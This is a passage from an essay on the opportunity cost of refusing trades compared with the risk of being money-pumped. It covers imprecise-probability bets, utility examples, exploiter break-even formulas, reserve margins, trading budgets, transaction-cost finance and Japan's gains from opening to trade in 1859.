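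But the same caution makes the agent miss Elga's five dollars when the bets come one after the other. Judged separately, neither bet is better on every probability, so it declines both. It does the same if it looks ahead. If it accepted Bet A, adding Bet B would turn a gamble into a certain $5. At 10 per cent, however, the gamble has an expected value of $12.50, so adding Bet B isn't better on every probability and the agent would keep Bet A alone. If it declined Bet A, it would decline Bet B too. At the start it is therefore choosing between Bet A alone and no bet, and it declines Bet A because that bet isn't better on every probability.

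Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, reaches a matching result about a rule called Maximality. Under Maximality, an option is permissible exactly when no alternative does better on every admissible probability. The rule therefore permits keeping the status quo in the same cases where Bewley's agent keeps it. Chandler proves that Maximality allows an agent to decline both bets, even if it is certain that it will choose rationally later, will remember what it chose and won't change its mind about the weather.

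### Is missing a sure gain as bad as a sure loss?

Elga thinks that declining both bets is irrational, because the agent can see in advance that accepting both would leave her better off whatever happens. He uses this to argue that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities. If someone's probability for rain is a range from 10 to 80 per cent, it seems natural to say that she may decline Bet A and may also decline Bet B. But then she may decline both, which he considers absurd.

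He admits that he has "no additional arguments" for this premise and asks the reader to imagine the case vividly and agree. But the philosopher Isaac Levi accepted that a rational agent might decline both bets, because he thought forbidding it would make people's probability judgements too rigid over time. Teddy Seidenfeld had heard that General George C. Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet, even at odds of 1:2. Seidenfeld replied that whether or not this was cowardice, "I am sure that cowards may be rational."

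Other defenders of imprecise probabilities want to say that an agent may decline either bet but not both. Elga considers three ways to defend this view and rejects them all. One is that declining Bet A changes the agent's opinion, narrowing her range to between 60 and 80 per cent, so that she then wants Bet B. But her choice of bet is not evidence about the weather. By the same reasoning, putting on a rain poncho would have to make a person more confident of rain, and putting on a suede jacket would have to make them less confident.

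Perhaps, instead, the agent declines Bet A while planning to accept Bet B. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Once Sally has declined Bet A, Bet B offers her the same prospects as if she had never been offered Bet A. It would be strange if rationality required her to accept Bet B only when she had already declined Bet A. She doesn't mind breaking a plan, so Elga finds a rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. He objects in much the same way to the idea that each refusal is rational but the sequence of two refusals isn't.

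This is Gustafsson's complaint about resolute choice, applied to a different setting. If Sally sticks to her plan, she will always end up with at least one of the bets.

Maximin, a decision rule for imprecise probabilities, also avoids the problem, and it does so without any plans. An agent that follows it chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose the agent's range is again 10 to 80 per cent. If it holds Bet A, its lowest expected value is −$5, and adding Bet B raises that to a guaranteed $5, so it adds Bet B. If it doesn't hold Bet A, the lowest expected value of Bet B is −$7.50, so it declines Bet B. Looking ahead, the agent sees that accepting Bet A leads to $5 and declining it leads to nothing, so it accepts both bets.

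Chandler proves that this works for any range, under the same assumptions about foresight and memory. If the lowest probability of rain is above 40 per cent, Bet B has a positive expected value across the whole range, so an agent that has declined Bet A will accept it. If the lowest probability is 40 per cent or less, the lowest expected value is at most zero for declining Bet A and at least $5 for accepting it, so the agent accepts Bet A. Either way, the agent takes at least one bet. Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that maximin escapes his argument, but notes that it sometimes makes an agent pay to avoid relevant information.

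Chandler also questions whether declining both bets is irrational. An agent should never choose an option if another is sure to turn out better, but the agent in the example never gets a single choice between taking both bets and taking neither. It decides on Bet A, then on Bet B. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, likewise argue that the case against imprecise probabilities rests on overly strong assumptions, and that an agent with such probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

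Another problem with maximin is that it can make an agent ambiguity-averse, meaning that the agent prefers bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. For example, it may prefer a bet on either side of a fair coin to a bet for or against extraterrestrial life. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that under general conditions such an agent is open to a money pump. They show that it will sometimes prefer one bet to another while knowing that it will lose this preference whatever it learns next, and that an exploiter can take advantage of this.

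None of these replies does much to support a refuser. Chandler compares five decision rules for imprecise probabilities, some of them very permissive. All five require an agent to accept the two bets if they are offered as a single package, because the choice is then between a certain $5 and nothing. The philosophers who defend declining both bets have in mind an agent that is offered them one at a time and can't say how likely rain is. A refuser would turn down the package too, even if it knew tomorrow's weather.

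Whether missing $5 is as bad as losing $5 depends partly on how much the agent has. If Jones has $300 and loses $5 a day, she has nothing left after sixty days. If she instead misses a sure gain of $5 a day, she still has her $300 and can start accepting the gain whenever she likes. Over a thousand days, however, she can lose at most $300 but miss $5,000 in gains. An agent close to ruin has good reason to worry more about losses, but not to decline a sure gain, since accepting one can't leave it with less money.

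That is true only if the other parties pay what they owe. Jones always has $15 to collect on one bet and $10 to pay on the other. Suppose the person who owes her the $15 fails to pay with probability d. She then gains $5 with probability 1 − d and loses $10 with probability d, so her expected gain is

5(1 − d) − 10d = 5 − 15d.

If there is any chance of default, her gain is no longer certain, and accepting the bets is profitable on average only if that chance is below one in three.

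## Calculating the expected value of the refused trades

Few trades are sure gains, so calculating what an agent gives up by refusing trades usually requires estimating how much each one would be worth to it and how often it will get good and bad offers. The examples below use invented numbers to illustrate the method. They don't show how much agents give up in practice.

### Two people with different holdings

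Suppose Alice has nine mushrooms and one pepper, while Bob has one mushroom and nine peppers. Both like to have some of each, and someone with x mushrooms and y peppers has utility

u = √(x × y).

Alice and Bob each start with a utility of √9 = 3. If Alice gives Bob four mushrooms for four peppers, each of them has five of both and a utility of √25 = 5. If either refuses, both stay at 3, which is 60 per cent of the utility they would have had after trading.

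A percentage of utility doesn't always mean much, because many scales can describe the same preferences. Alice would make the same choices between baskets of vegetables if her utility were x × y, but refusing would then leave her with 9 out of 25, or 36 per cent. The square root is more convenient because doubling everything Alice owns doubles her utility. She is as well off with nine mushrooms and one pepper as with three of each, which is 60 per cent of the five of each she could have had by trading. The economics exercise *Edgeworth Box and Contract Curve* gives its two consumers the same square-root function.

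The cost of refusing depends on how much Alice's and Bob's holdings differ.

| Alice's holdings | Bob's holdings | Utility without trade | Share of the 5 they could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | (1, 9) | 3.00 | 60% |
| (8, 2) | (2, 8) | 4.00 | 80% |
| (7, 3) | (3, 7) | 4.58 | 92% |
| (6, 4) | (4, 6) | 4.90 | 98% |

If Alice has 5 + d mushrooms and 5 − d peppers, and Bob has the reverse, an agent that refuses to trade keeps √(1 − (d/5)²) of the value it could have had by trading. For small differences, doubling d roughly quadruples the loss, from 2 per cent when d is 1 to 8 per cent when d is 2. When d is 5, Alice has all the mushrooms and Bob has all the peppers, and a refuser loses all of that value.

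The table also shows that most of the gain comes early. Swapping one mushroom for one pepper moves them from the top row to the second and gives half of the improvement from 3 to 5.

These figures assume that Alice and Bob swap one for one. But Bob would accept any deal that leaves him above 3, so if Alice bargains well, she could end up with almost seven of each. She would then lose nearly 4 by refusing. If Bob is the better bargainer, she might end up barely above 3, and by refusing she would give up almost nothing while he would lose nearly 4. Economists call the set of such outcomes the contract curve. Its points "exhaust gains from trade", as the lecture notes *Edgeworth* put it, but divide those gains differently.

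### A stream of offers

Most agents deal with many traders and don't know in advance what each will propose. Suppose that offers arrive one at a time and that the net value of each to the agent is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. An agent that can see what each offer is worth accepts the favourable half, which are worth 0.5 on average. It therefore earns

½ × ½ = 0.25 per offer.

A refuser earns nothing, so after a thousand offers it is 250 behind an agent that accepts only the good ones. An agent that accepts every offer also earns nothing on average, because the bad offers cancel out the good ones.

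An agent that chooses which trades to accept can gain even if the typical offer is bad. Suppose the values of the offers are spread evenly from −3 to 1, so that the average offer loses 1. A quarter of the offers are still favourable, and accepting only those gains the agent an average of 0.125 per offer. If the values are instead spread evenly from −9 to 1, the agent gains an average of 0.05 per offer.

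But examining offers takes time. If working out what an offer is worth costs the agent c, it earns 0.25 − c per offer in the original example and 0.05 − c in the last one. In that last case, a refuser does better than an agent that examines every offer if c is more than 0.05. For the same reason, people are probably right to delete spam unread, even though a few messages may contain real bargains.

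The agent may also make mistakes. If it judges whether an offer is favourable correctly with probability r, whatever the size of the gain or loss, it earns

0.25r − 0.25(1 − r) = 0.25(2r − 1).

An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time earns 0.15 per offer on average. If judging is free, any agent that is right more than half the time earns more than the refuser.

*Tight Regret Bounds for Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (2025) describes a problem in which an intermediary must learn what price to post. Each round brings a new seller, who values an item at S, and a new buyer, who values it at B. The gain from a sale is B − S. The intermediary's regret is how far its total gains fall short of those from the best single price, chosen with hindsight. In *Bilateral Trade* (2021), Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues proved that if buyers' and sellers' values are independent and not too concentrated,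 the lowest achievable regret over T rounds grows in proportion to T^(2/3), so regret per round shrinks towards zero. An intermediary that never allowed a sale would fall behind by about the same amount every round, as long as some price would have produced gains on average.

However, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found that regret grows in proportion to T if an adversary chooses the values, so learning no longer guarantees that the shortfall per round will disappear. *Optimal Online Learning in Bilateral Trade Through Interest* (2026) reports that later researchers overcame this by letting the intermediary lose money in some rounds, as long as it doesn't lose money overall. An intermediary isn't in the same position as a trader, but the result suggests that a rule against losing on any single deal can forgo much more value than a rule against losing in total.

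### Adding exploiters

Now suppose the agent can't tell good offers from bad ones until it has accepted them. A share q of the offers come from exploiters and cost it l each, and the others gain it g each. If it accepts everything, its expected gain per offer is

(1 − q) × g − q × l.

Refusing everything is better if this is negative, which happens when

q > g / (g + l).

If the agent gains 1 from a good offer and loses 4 to an exploiter, the break-even share of exploiters is 1/5, or 20 per cent. If it loses 99 to an exploiter, the share is 1 per cent. The one-in-three limit on the chance of default in the weather bets comes from the same formula. The sociologist James Coleman weighed potential losses against gains in the same way in *Foundations of social theory* to explain when people trust each other.

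Here q is the share of offers that are bad, which can be much larger than the share of traders who are exploiters. If 5 per cent of traders are exploiters but each makes ten times as many offers as an honest trader, about 34 per cent of the offers are bad. An agent in that market should refuse everything rather than accept everything.

The agent would do better still by checking the offers. Suppose a check rejects 90 per cent of exploiters but also 10 per cent of honest traders. The agent then gains an average of 0.9 from each honest offer and loses an average of 0.4 on each exploiter's offer, so it breaks even when exploiters make 69 per cent of the offers (0.9/1.3), up from 20 per cent without the check. If exploiters make 30 per cent of the offers, the agent loses an average of 0.5 per offer by accepting everything, breaks even by refusing everything, and earns 0.51 by checking, minus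 the cost of the check.

The formula treats a loss of 4 as exactly four times as bad as missing a gain of 1, but people may give more weight to being cheated. Cheshire and Cook (2004) describe an experiment in which Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe let people either stay with their current partner or enter a pool of strangers. The expected return was higher in the pool, but participants gave up sizeable gains to reduce the risk of meeting an opportunist. They did this by continuing to trade with the partner they knew, rather than by refusing to trade.

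### When the pump can run again

Let q now be the share of partners who are exploiters. If an exploiter can pump the agent k times while an honest partner trades with it m times, the break-even share becomes

(m × g) / (m × g + k × l).

| Number of trades or rounds | Break-even share with g = 1 and l = 4 |
|---|---|
| One honest trade, one round of the pump | 20% |
| One honest trade, ten rounds of the pump | 2.4% |
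| Ten honest trades, ten rounds of the pump | 20% |
| Ten honest trades, one round of the pump | 71% |

Repeated trading makes refusal look much better only if bad relationships last longer than good ones. An agent that drops a partner after one losing round and keeps trading with honest partners can deal with strangers without losing overall, even when most of them are exploiters. But it has to notice that it has lost, and Jones won't if she judges each swap separately.

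If she never notices, the pump stops only when her money runs out. If she has $300 to lose and would gain $1 from an honest partner, her break-even share is 1/301, or about a third of one per cent. The break-even share is even lower if she would need some of the $300 to make other trades later.

### Adding up gains without a utility scale

The calculations so far have put a single value on each offer. This isn't possible for Jones's ice cream, because adding up her three preferences credits her with $4.50 for ending up with the vanilla she started with. Nishimura (2012) points out in *The transitive core* that a policymaker who took cyclic preferences at face value would face the same problem. By giving someone one good after another around her cycle, the policymaker could apparently make her better off for free, as often as he liked.

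Jones can still say how strongly she prefers one flavour to another. Economists can record this with a preference function r(x, y), which gives a number to each pair of goods. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) credits this idea to a 1974 paper by Shafer. If an agent has a utility function, r(x, y) can be u(x) − u(y), and the numbers around any circle of goods then add up to zero, but Jones's numbers do not.

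To calculate an opportunity cost, one needs a measure of value that doesn't have this problem. Suppose Jones is looking after her aunt's bicycle and pint of vanilla. A neighbour offers $40 for the bicycle, and Mr Whippee offers the usual three swaps at a dollar each. Jones thinks the bicycle is worth $25, but her aunt is fond of it and values it at $50. Her aunt also values strawberry at $3 more than either of the other flavours.

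| What counts | Best policy | Opportunity cost of refusal | Break-even share of exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money only | Sell the bicycle | $40 | 93% |
| Money and goods outside Jones's cycle | Sell the bicycle | $15 | 83% |
| The aunt's valuation | Keep the bicycle and buy strawberry | $2 | 40% |

The last column assumes that each honest offer is worth the amount in the column before it and that each exploiter takes Jones round the cycle once, costing Jones three dollars. The same refusal costs twenty times as much on one measure as on another, and which trade Jones should have made also depends on the measure.

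### Counting only money

Valuing trades by the change in the agent's money is easy, but it overstates the value of selling because it ignores the loss of the item sold. It also counts every purchase as a loss, even lunch for someone who is hungry. An agent that mostly buys things would therefore appear to gain by refusing all trades.

Money works better as a measure of what an exploiter could take. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives an example, adapted here to coffee and tea. A shopper buys one bag of coffee and two of tea when coffee costs $1 and tea costs $2. Later the prices are reversed, and she buys two bags of coffee and one of tea. She spends $5 each time. If she had made the purchases in the opposite order, she would have spent $4 each time for the same goods. A trader who bought each bundle when it was cheap and sold it to her when it was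 expensive could make $2.

Lanier and colleagues prove that the most money a trader could extract in this way equals the waste in the shopper's choices, measured by whichever well-behaved utility function makes that waste smallest. You can calculate this amount without knowing her actual utility function. But they warn that such a pump isn't always a sign of irrationality. Someone who buys more festive goods in the festive season, when they are expensive, may want them more then.

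A refuser does perfectly on the measure Echenique, Lee and Shum propose in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, because a shopper who never buys anything can't buy things at the wrong time. The measure counts the losses that refusal prevents but leaves out the value of the refused trades. For ordinary shoppers, those losses may be small. The paper estimates them at about 6 per cent of food spending, or $13 a month, for typical inconsistent households in its supermarket data. A household that stopped buying food would avoid that loss but have nothing to eat.

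### Counting only goods outside the cycle

Jones's preferences about bicycles and cash are consistent, so one could trust those and ignore her preferences between flavours. This gives the $15 in the table. Nishimura starts from the similar idea that if someone prefers x to y, and this preference isn't part of any cycle, it is reasonable to conclude that x is better for her.

If we apply that test strictly, we can't even conclude that losing three dollars is bad for Jones, because her preference for keeping them is part of a cycle. Suppose she has vanilla and three dollars. She prefers strawberry and two dollars to what she has, chocolate and one dollar to strawberry and two dollars, and vanilla and no money to chocolate and one dollar. But she also prefers the vanilla and three dollars she started with to vanilla and no money.

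The rule Nishimura derives, the transitive core, avoids this. It ranks x at least as high as y if two conditions hold for every alternative z. If the agent likes z at least as much as x, she also likes z at least as much as y. If she likes y at least as much as z, she also likes x at least as much as z. Vanilla with three dollars passes this test against vanilla without them, because the extra money counts in its favour whatever Jones compares it with. Under this rule, the pump is therefore a loss.

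The rule doesn't rank strawberry above vanilla, though, even before the fee. Jones prefers strawberry to vanilla by $1.50 when she compares them directly. But she also prefers vanilla to chocolate and chocolate to strawberry by $1.50 each, which suggests that vanilla is worth $3 more than strawberry. The rule would count a move from vanilla to strawberry as an improvement only if Jones also received at least $3.

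Leaving a comparison open doesn't mean that the goods are equally valuable, so we should treat $15 as the part of the opportunity cost that we can be sure of. If an agent's preference cycles included everything it cared about, we might calculate an opportunity cost of zero with this method, even if the refused trades would have benefited the agent greatly.

We can learn more about the flavours from a test in Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond revealed preference*. Roughly, x is better than y if the agent never chooses y when x is available. To apply the test, we need to know which flavour Jones would take if offered all three. Suppose she would take chocolate. Then she never chooses vanilla when strawberry is available, so strawberry counts as better than vanilla, and a refuser misses something by keeping the vanilla. If she would take vanilla from the three instead, while making the same choices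 between pairs, neither strawberry nor chocolate counts as better than vanilla.

We could also find the scale that best fits Jones's preferences and see how badly it fits. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) shows how to split the strengths of pairwise preferences into a set of scores and a cyclic remainder. Jones's best-fitting scores are equal, because she prefers each flavour to one of the others by $1.50 and prefers the third flavour to it by the same amount. Her preferences therefore fall entirely in the remainder. Jiang and colleagues treat a large remainder as a sign that the data have no reasonable overall ranking, so the equal scores aren't good evidence that she would be equally happy with any flavour.

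### Using the owner's valuation

If an agent acts for someone else, its own preferences may not be the right ones to count. Jones would have sold her aunt's bicycle for $40 and thought she had made $15, but her aunt would have lost $10. By refusing all trades, Jones avoids that loss but also doesn't get the strawberry.

This problem also arises when people let language models make purchases or investments. Cyclic preferences may not be the main difficulty there, since *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that their probability fell below 1 per cent in the largest models it covered. But a model's preferences can be consistent and still differ from its owner's. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated how much models acting as travel agents would pay for various features, and found that the amounts varied by model.

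Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. They described each model's choices with the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is its standard deviation in per cent, and β measures how much the model dislikes risk. Their estimates of β ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114. Now consider an offer to exchange a portfolio with an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent for one with a return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 30 per cent. At the lowest β, refusing it gives up 4.15 points of value. At the highest, refusing it avoids a loss of 3.48 points. Someone who wants to know what refusal costs her needs to use her own β, whichever model she employs.

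Buchanan and Foster also trained one model to follow two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched both levels. An owner could therefore give an agent her own valuation instead of telling it to refuse, at least for choices as simple as these. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that she can't specify her preferences in advance for every decision the agent will face.

The owner's preferences may not be consistent either. If the agent works for a committee whose majority preferences form a cycle, asking the committee what the trades are worth raises the same problem again.

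## Comparing blanket refusal with rules that refuse less

An agent that doubts its own judgement can protect itself without refusing every trade. It could trade only when the gain looks large, or only with money it can afford to lose. These rules allow some losses that blanket refusal would prevent, but they usually give up much less of the gain from good trades.

### Demanding a minimum gain

A reserve margin is the minimum apparent gain an agent demands before it accepts a trade. Suppose again that the values of offers are spread evenly between −1 and 1. An agent with a margin of m accepts only offers worth at least m. These make up (1 − m)/2 of all offers and are worth (1 + m)/2 on average, so the agent earns

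(1 − m)/2 × (1 + m)/2 = (1 − m²)/4 per offer.

| Margin | Favourable offers declined | Earned per offer | Value given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.25 | None |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.2475 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1875 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.09 | 64% |
| 1 | All | 0 | All |

With a margin of 0.1, the agent turns away a tenth of the good offers but loses only a hundredth of the value, because the offers it declines are worth little. The loss can be much larger if each of an agent's gains is small. A shopkeeper who makes five cents on each of a thousand sales a day would lose her entire $50 daily profit if she demanded ten cents a sale.

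A margin protects an agent whose tastes are consistent but who misjudges what things are worth to it. Suppose Jones really values every flavour at $5 but is easily tempted. Whatever Mr Whippee offers her seems worth $5.75, and whatever she is holding seems worth $4.25. Each swap then seems to gain her $1.50, and he can pump her as before.

If an agent misjudges each holding by at most d, it can overestimate the difference between two holdings by at most 2d. Therefore

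true gain ≥ apparent gain − 2d.

If an agent accepts only trades that seem to gain it more than 2d, every trade it accepts is a true improvement, so no series of them can be a money pump. For Jones, d is 75 cents, so the margin is $1.50. After Mr Whippee's fee, however small, every swap seems to gain her less than $1.50, so she declines them all. She still sells the bicycle, which gains her $15.

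The margin also makes her decline some good trades, since she may underestimate a gain by up to 2d. But she never declines a trade whose true gain is more than 4d ($3 in her case). If she chose a smaller margin, m, she could lose up to 2d − m on each swap. With a $1 margin, she could lose up to 50 cents a swap, with no limit on the number of swaps.

Jones could estimate d by pricing the same pint on several days and seeing how much her answers vary. This wouldn't reveal a mistake she makes every time, but an exploiter can't use such a mistake to pump her. If she always overrates chocolate by 75 cents, she may pay too much for it once, but her judgements still form a consistent scale.

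If Jones's preferences really are cyclic, however, there is no true scale of value for her judgements to approximate. Suppose she misjudges nothing and prefers each flavour to the one before by $1.50. A margin of one dollar only forces Mr Whippee to cut his fee to 50 cents, so her $300 lasts two hundred rounds instead of one hundred. A margin above $1.50 would stop him. But if she preferred each flavour by $20, she would need a margin above $20, which would also stop her from selling the bicycle. She could demand a large gain on ice cream and a small one on everything else, but only if she knew which of her preferences formed the cycle.

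### Setting a trading budget

A trading budget is a fixed sum set aside for trades, which caps what the agent can lose. Suppose Jones puts $10 in a purse, leaves the rest of her money at home, and trades only with what is in the purse. If she meets honest traders, she will gain $50. If she meets an exploiter, she will lose the $10. Where q is the chance of being pumped, she expects to make

50(1 − q) − 10q = 50 − 60q.

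Trading therefore beats refusing as long as q is below 5/6. When Jones put all $300 at risk for a gain of $1, her break-even share of exploiters was 1/301. If she takes $3 with her, that share rises to 1/4.

These are averages, and someone who can't spare the $10 may reasonably want better odds. If the chance of being pumped is 80 per cent, Jones expects to gain $2 by trading, but she will lose the $10 four times out of five.

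The budget protects Jones even if her preferences are strongly cyclic, the trader knows more than she does, or he uses a hundred names. She doesn't have to remember past swaps, because she stops when the purse is empty. She can also put her winnings back in it without ever being more than $10 down overall. But if she adds $10 from her savings every week, she can lose $520 in a year.

Jones also has to make sure she can't lose more than the purse contains. If a trader lets her buy on credit, she may owe him money after the purse is empty. An exploiter can take goods as easily as cash, so if Jones decides to risk nothing worth more than $10, she can't sell her bicycle.

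A budget can even make an agent miss a sure gain. Each of Elga's two bets on the weather can lose $10, but together they guarantee a gain of $5. If Jones sets aside enough to cover the worst result of each bet separately, Bet A uses up her whole budget, so she can't accept Bet B and is left with a gamble. She can avoid this by applying the limit to the worst combined result of all her trades, but then she has to work out how their outcomes are related.

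### Remembering rejected options

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed that agents with incomplete preferences can protect themselves by never choosing an option they consider worse than one they turned down earlier. An agent that can't rank Bet A against a dollar may still swap the dollar for the bet, but it won't then give up the bet and end up with nothing, because it considers that worse than keeping the dollar. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them, Thornley's rule never requires it to act against a preference. Jones's preferences aren't transitive, and she may be unable to follow the rule. Once she has swapped vanilla for strawberry, she must decline the chocolate, because she likes it less than the vanilla she gave up. But then she has turned down chocolate, which she prefers to strawberry even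 after paying the fee. If Mr Whippee repeats his offer, she breaks the rule whether she accepts or declines.

### When staying put is cheap

An agent that already has nearly what it wants loses little by declining trades, whatever rule it follows. Suppose its value changes smoothly around its best position. The curve is flat at the top, so being a small distance e from that position reduces value by an amount roughly proportional to e². Economists call this a second-order loss. In 1985, George Akerlof and Janet Yellen used the term "near-rational" for inertia of this kind. A firm that leaves its prices slightly wrong loses very little, but many firms doing so can noticeably affect the economy.

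Investment gives a clear example. Gerhold, Guasoni and colleagues (2011), in *Transaction Costs, Trading Volume, and the Liquidity Premium*, consider an investor who divides her money between a safe asset and a risky one, such as a stock. In one of their examples, the stock is expected to return 8 percentage points a year more than the safe asset, with a standard deviation of 16 points. The investor's relative risk aversion, a measure of how much she dislikes risk, is 5. If trading were free, she would do best by keeping

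0.08 / (5 × 0.16²) = 62.5 per cent

of her money in the stock. If she keeps a share that differs from this by e, written as a fraction, the result is as bad for her as losing

½ × 5 × 0.16² × e² = 0.064e²

of her wealth each year.

| Share kept in the stock | Distance from the best share | Yearly loss on $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 points | $0.04 |
| 52.5% | 10 points | $0.64 |
| 42.5% | 20 points | $2.56 |
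| 22.5% | 40 points | $10.24 |
| None | 62.5 points | $25.00 |

Now suppose she receives 1 per cent less when she sells the stock than she would pay to buy it. Under Gerhold and colleagues' formula, she should do nothing while the stock makes up between about 58 and 67 per cent of her portfolio, and otherwise trade just enough to stay within those limits. Compared with free trading, this costs her the equivalent of about 12 cents a year on $1,000, including what she pays to trade. A refuser who starts with everything in the safe asset keeps it there and loses $25 a year (the bottom row of the table), about two hundred times as much.

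*Asymptotics for Fixed Transaction Costs* (2013) explains how wide this no-trade range should be. If the investor lets her portfolio drift up to a distance x from the best position, she loses an amount proportional to x² from holding the wrong mix. But she also trades less, so her trading costs fall in proportion to 1/x. Leaving out the constants, she should choose x to minimise

x² + λ/x,

where λ is the cost of trading a dollar's worth of stock. The best x is proportional to λ^(1/3), and her total loss is proportional to λ^(2/3). So if a small trading cost becomes eight times as large, the range only doubles in width and the loss quadruples.

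If the fee is the same for every trade, regardless of the trade's size, the investor should let her portfolio drift even further before trading. When she does trade, she should return all the way to the best position. The time a randomly moving portfolio takes to drift a distance x grows with x², so the second term becomes λ/x². The width of the range is then proportional to λ^(1/4) and the loss to λ^(1/2).

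Constantinides (1986) concluded in *Capital Market Equilibrium with Transaction Costs* that investors respond to large trading costs by trading far less often, and that they lose little by doing so. The liquidity premium measures this loss as the yearly return an investor would give up to make trading free. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2020) report in *Incomplete Information and the Liquidity Premium Puzzle* that the premium in Constantinides's model was only about 0.07 percentage points when trading cost 1 per cent.

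### When the best position moves

A refuser benefits from this result only if its status quo is close to the best position and stays there. Suppose the investor starts with 62.5 per cent in the stock and refuses all trades. If the stock outgrows the safe asset by a steady 8 per cent a year, its share of her portfolio rises above the no-trade range after about two and a half years. After ten years the share is about 78 per cent, even though the mix she considers best hasn't changed.

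Inertia costs an investor much more if her circumstances change too. Lynch and Tan (2002), in *Explaining the Magnitude of Liquidity Premia*, modelled an investor who pays 2 per cent to trade. In their standard case, she replaces about 4 per cent of her portfolio a year, and her liquidity premium, the return she would give up to avoid the trading cost, is only 0.079 percentage points. They then let expected returns vary and gave her unexpected gains and losses of cash. In one version, windfalls tend to arrive when expected stock returns are high. The extra cash lowers the share of her wealth in stock just when she wants to raise it, and the liquidity premium is 31 times as large as in the standard case.

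When Lynch and Tan also let the trading cost vary, they found a premium as high as 4.55 percentage points, or 57 times the standard figure. A premium that high depends on a particular pattern of correlations between the investor's windfalls, expected returns and trading costs. They found the same pattern in US data, but the correlations they estimated gave a premium of only 1.56 points. They describe those estimates as very noisy.

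Jang, Koo and colleagues (2007), in *Liquidity Premia and Transaction Costs*, also found that the small losses in Constantinides's model depend on investment opportunities staying the same. In their model, the market switches between good and bad periods, and the premium is about 0.50 points for each point of trading cost. Chen and colleagues hid the switches, so the investor has to infer them from past prices. With a trading cost of 1.4 per cent, the premium per point of cost rose from 0.64 to 1.22. The investor spent only 40 per cent as much on trading as one who could see the switches, but lost more by holding the wrong amount of stock. An agent that waits because it is unsure can therefore do worse even though it saves on fees.

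All these investors can trade when their holdings are far enough from what they want, so their losses understate the loss from never trading. A person with a job she likes and sensibly invested savings may lose almost nothing by ignoring every offer for a month, but a new graduate with no job could lose a month's wages, and far more if she kept refusing.

### Choosing between the rules

A reserve margin suits an agent whose preferences are basically consistent and who has some idea of how large its mistakes are. An agent that suspects its preferences are cyclic, but doesn't know where, is safer with a trading budget. It can also use both, so that the margin makes an exploiter charge less for each swap and the budget limits the total he can take. Blanket refusal makes sense mainly when the agent can't keep to a budget, or when good offers are so rare that they aren't worth looking for.

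The table includes the rules against unsolicited and repeated offers, and the rule that let Jones accept only swaps that beat both her current and her starting position. It counts only losses to money pumps.

| Rule | Largest possible loss | Value forgone | What the agent must know or remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline everything | Nothing | All gains from trade | Nothing |
| Decline unsolicited offers | Everything it has | Good trades that it wouldn't have looked for | Who proposed the trade |
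| Decline repeated exchanges | One fee for each pair of goods, and it may end with a good it likes less | Regular purchases, such as bread | Every past exchange |
| Accept only what beats the current and starting positions | Whatever it has gained since the start | Trades that pay off only together with later ones | What it held at the start |
| Reserve margin of m | Nothing if m is at least twice its largest misjudgement; everything if its preferences are cyclic by more than m | A share m² of the gains in the even stream of offers | How badly it can misjudge a holding |
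| Trading budget of b | b | Trades that put more than b at risk | How much of the budget is left |
| Thornley's rule | Nothing if its strict preferences are transitive; no guarantee if they are cyclic | Trades that end in something worse than an option it turned down | Every option it has turned down, and which trades are coming |

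## Evidence on the cost of not trading, from countries and from experiments

The numbers in the earlier examples were invented. Economists have estimated how much poorer some countries became by closing themselves to foreign trade, which gives some idea of the real cost of refusing to trade. Economists and psychologists have also run experiments in which people turn down trades that standard theory predicts they will make, and these help to explain why people refuse.

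### Japan before and after 1859

Japan's rulers began to close the country in 1639 because they saw Christian converts and their Portuguese supporters as a threat. They forbade Japanese people to leave the home islands and admitted only one Dutch ship and a few Chinese junks a year. By the mid-1840s, Japan exported goods worth about 1.2 cents per person a year. An American naval squadron arrived in 1853, and Japan opened its ports to trade in July 1859 under a treaty signed in 1858. Exports reached 17 cents per person in 1860.

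Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, ask how much richer Japan would have had to be in 1851–53 to afford what it could have consumed by trading. They take the quantities that Japan imported and exported between 1868 and 1875, scale them down to allow for economic growth, and value them at the prices Japanese people paid before the opening. Then

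gain from trade ≤ value of imports at the old prices − value of exports at the old prices.

Suppose a roll of cotton cloth cost as much as two pounds of silk in Japan when it was closed to trade, and a foreign merchant would give a roll for one pound. At the old Japanese prices, Japan gets cloth worth two pounds of silk for one pound, so it gains a pound of silk. This is an upper limit on the true gain, which may be smaller because growing more silk takes land and workers away from other goods, and each extra pound may take more of them than the last.

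The limit is 0.219 ryō (a gold coin) per person. Japan had no national accounts in the 1850s, so Bernhofen and Brown estimated income per person from an 1840s survey of one region and from national figures for around 1880. Their estimates range from 2.4 to 4.1 ryō, which puts the limit between 5.4 and 9.1 per cent of income. They conclude that the gain was at most 8 or 9 per cent.

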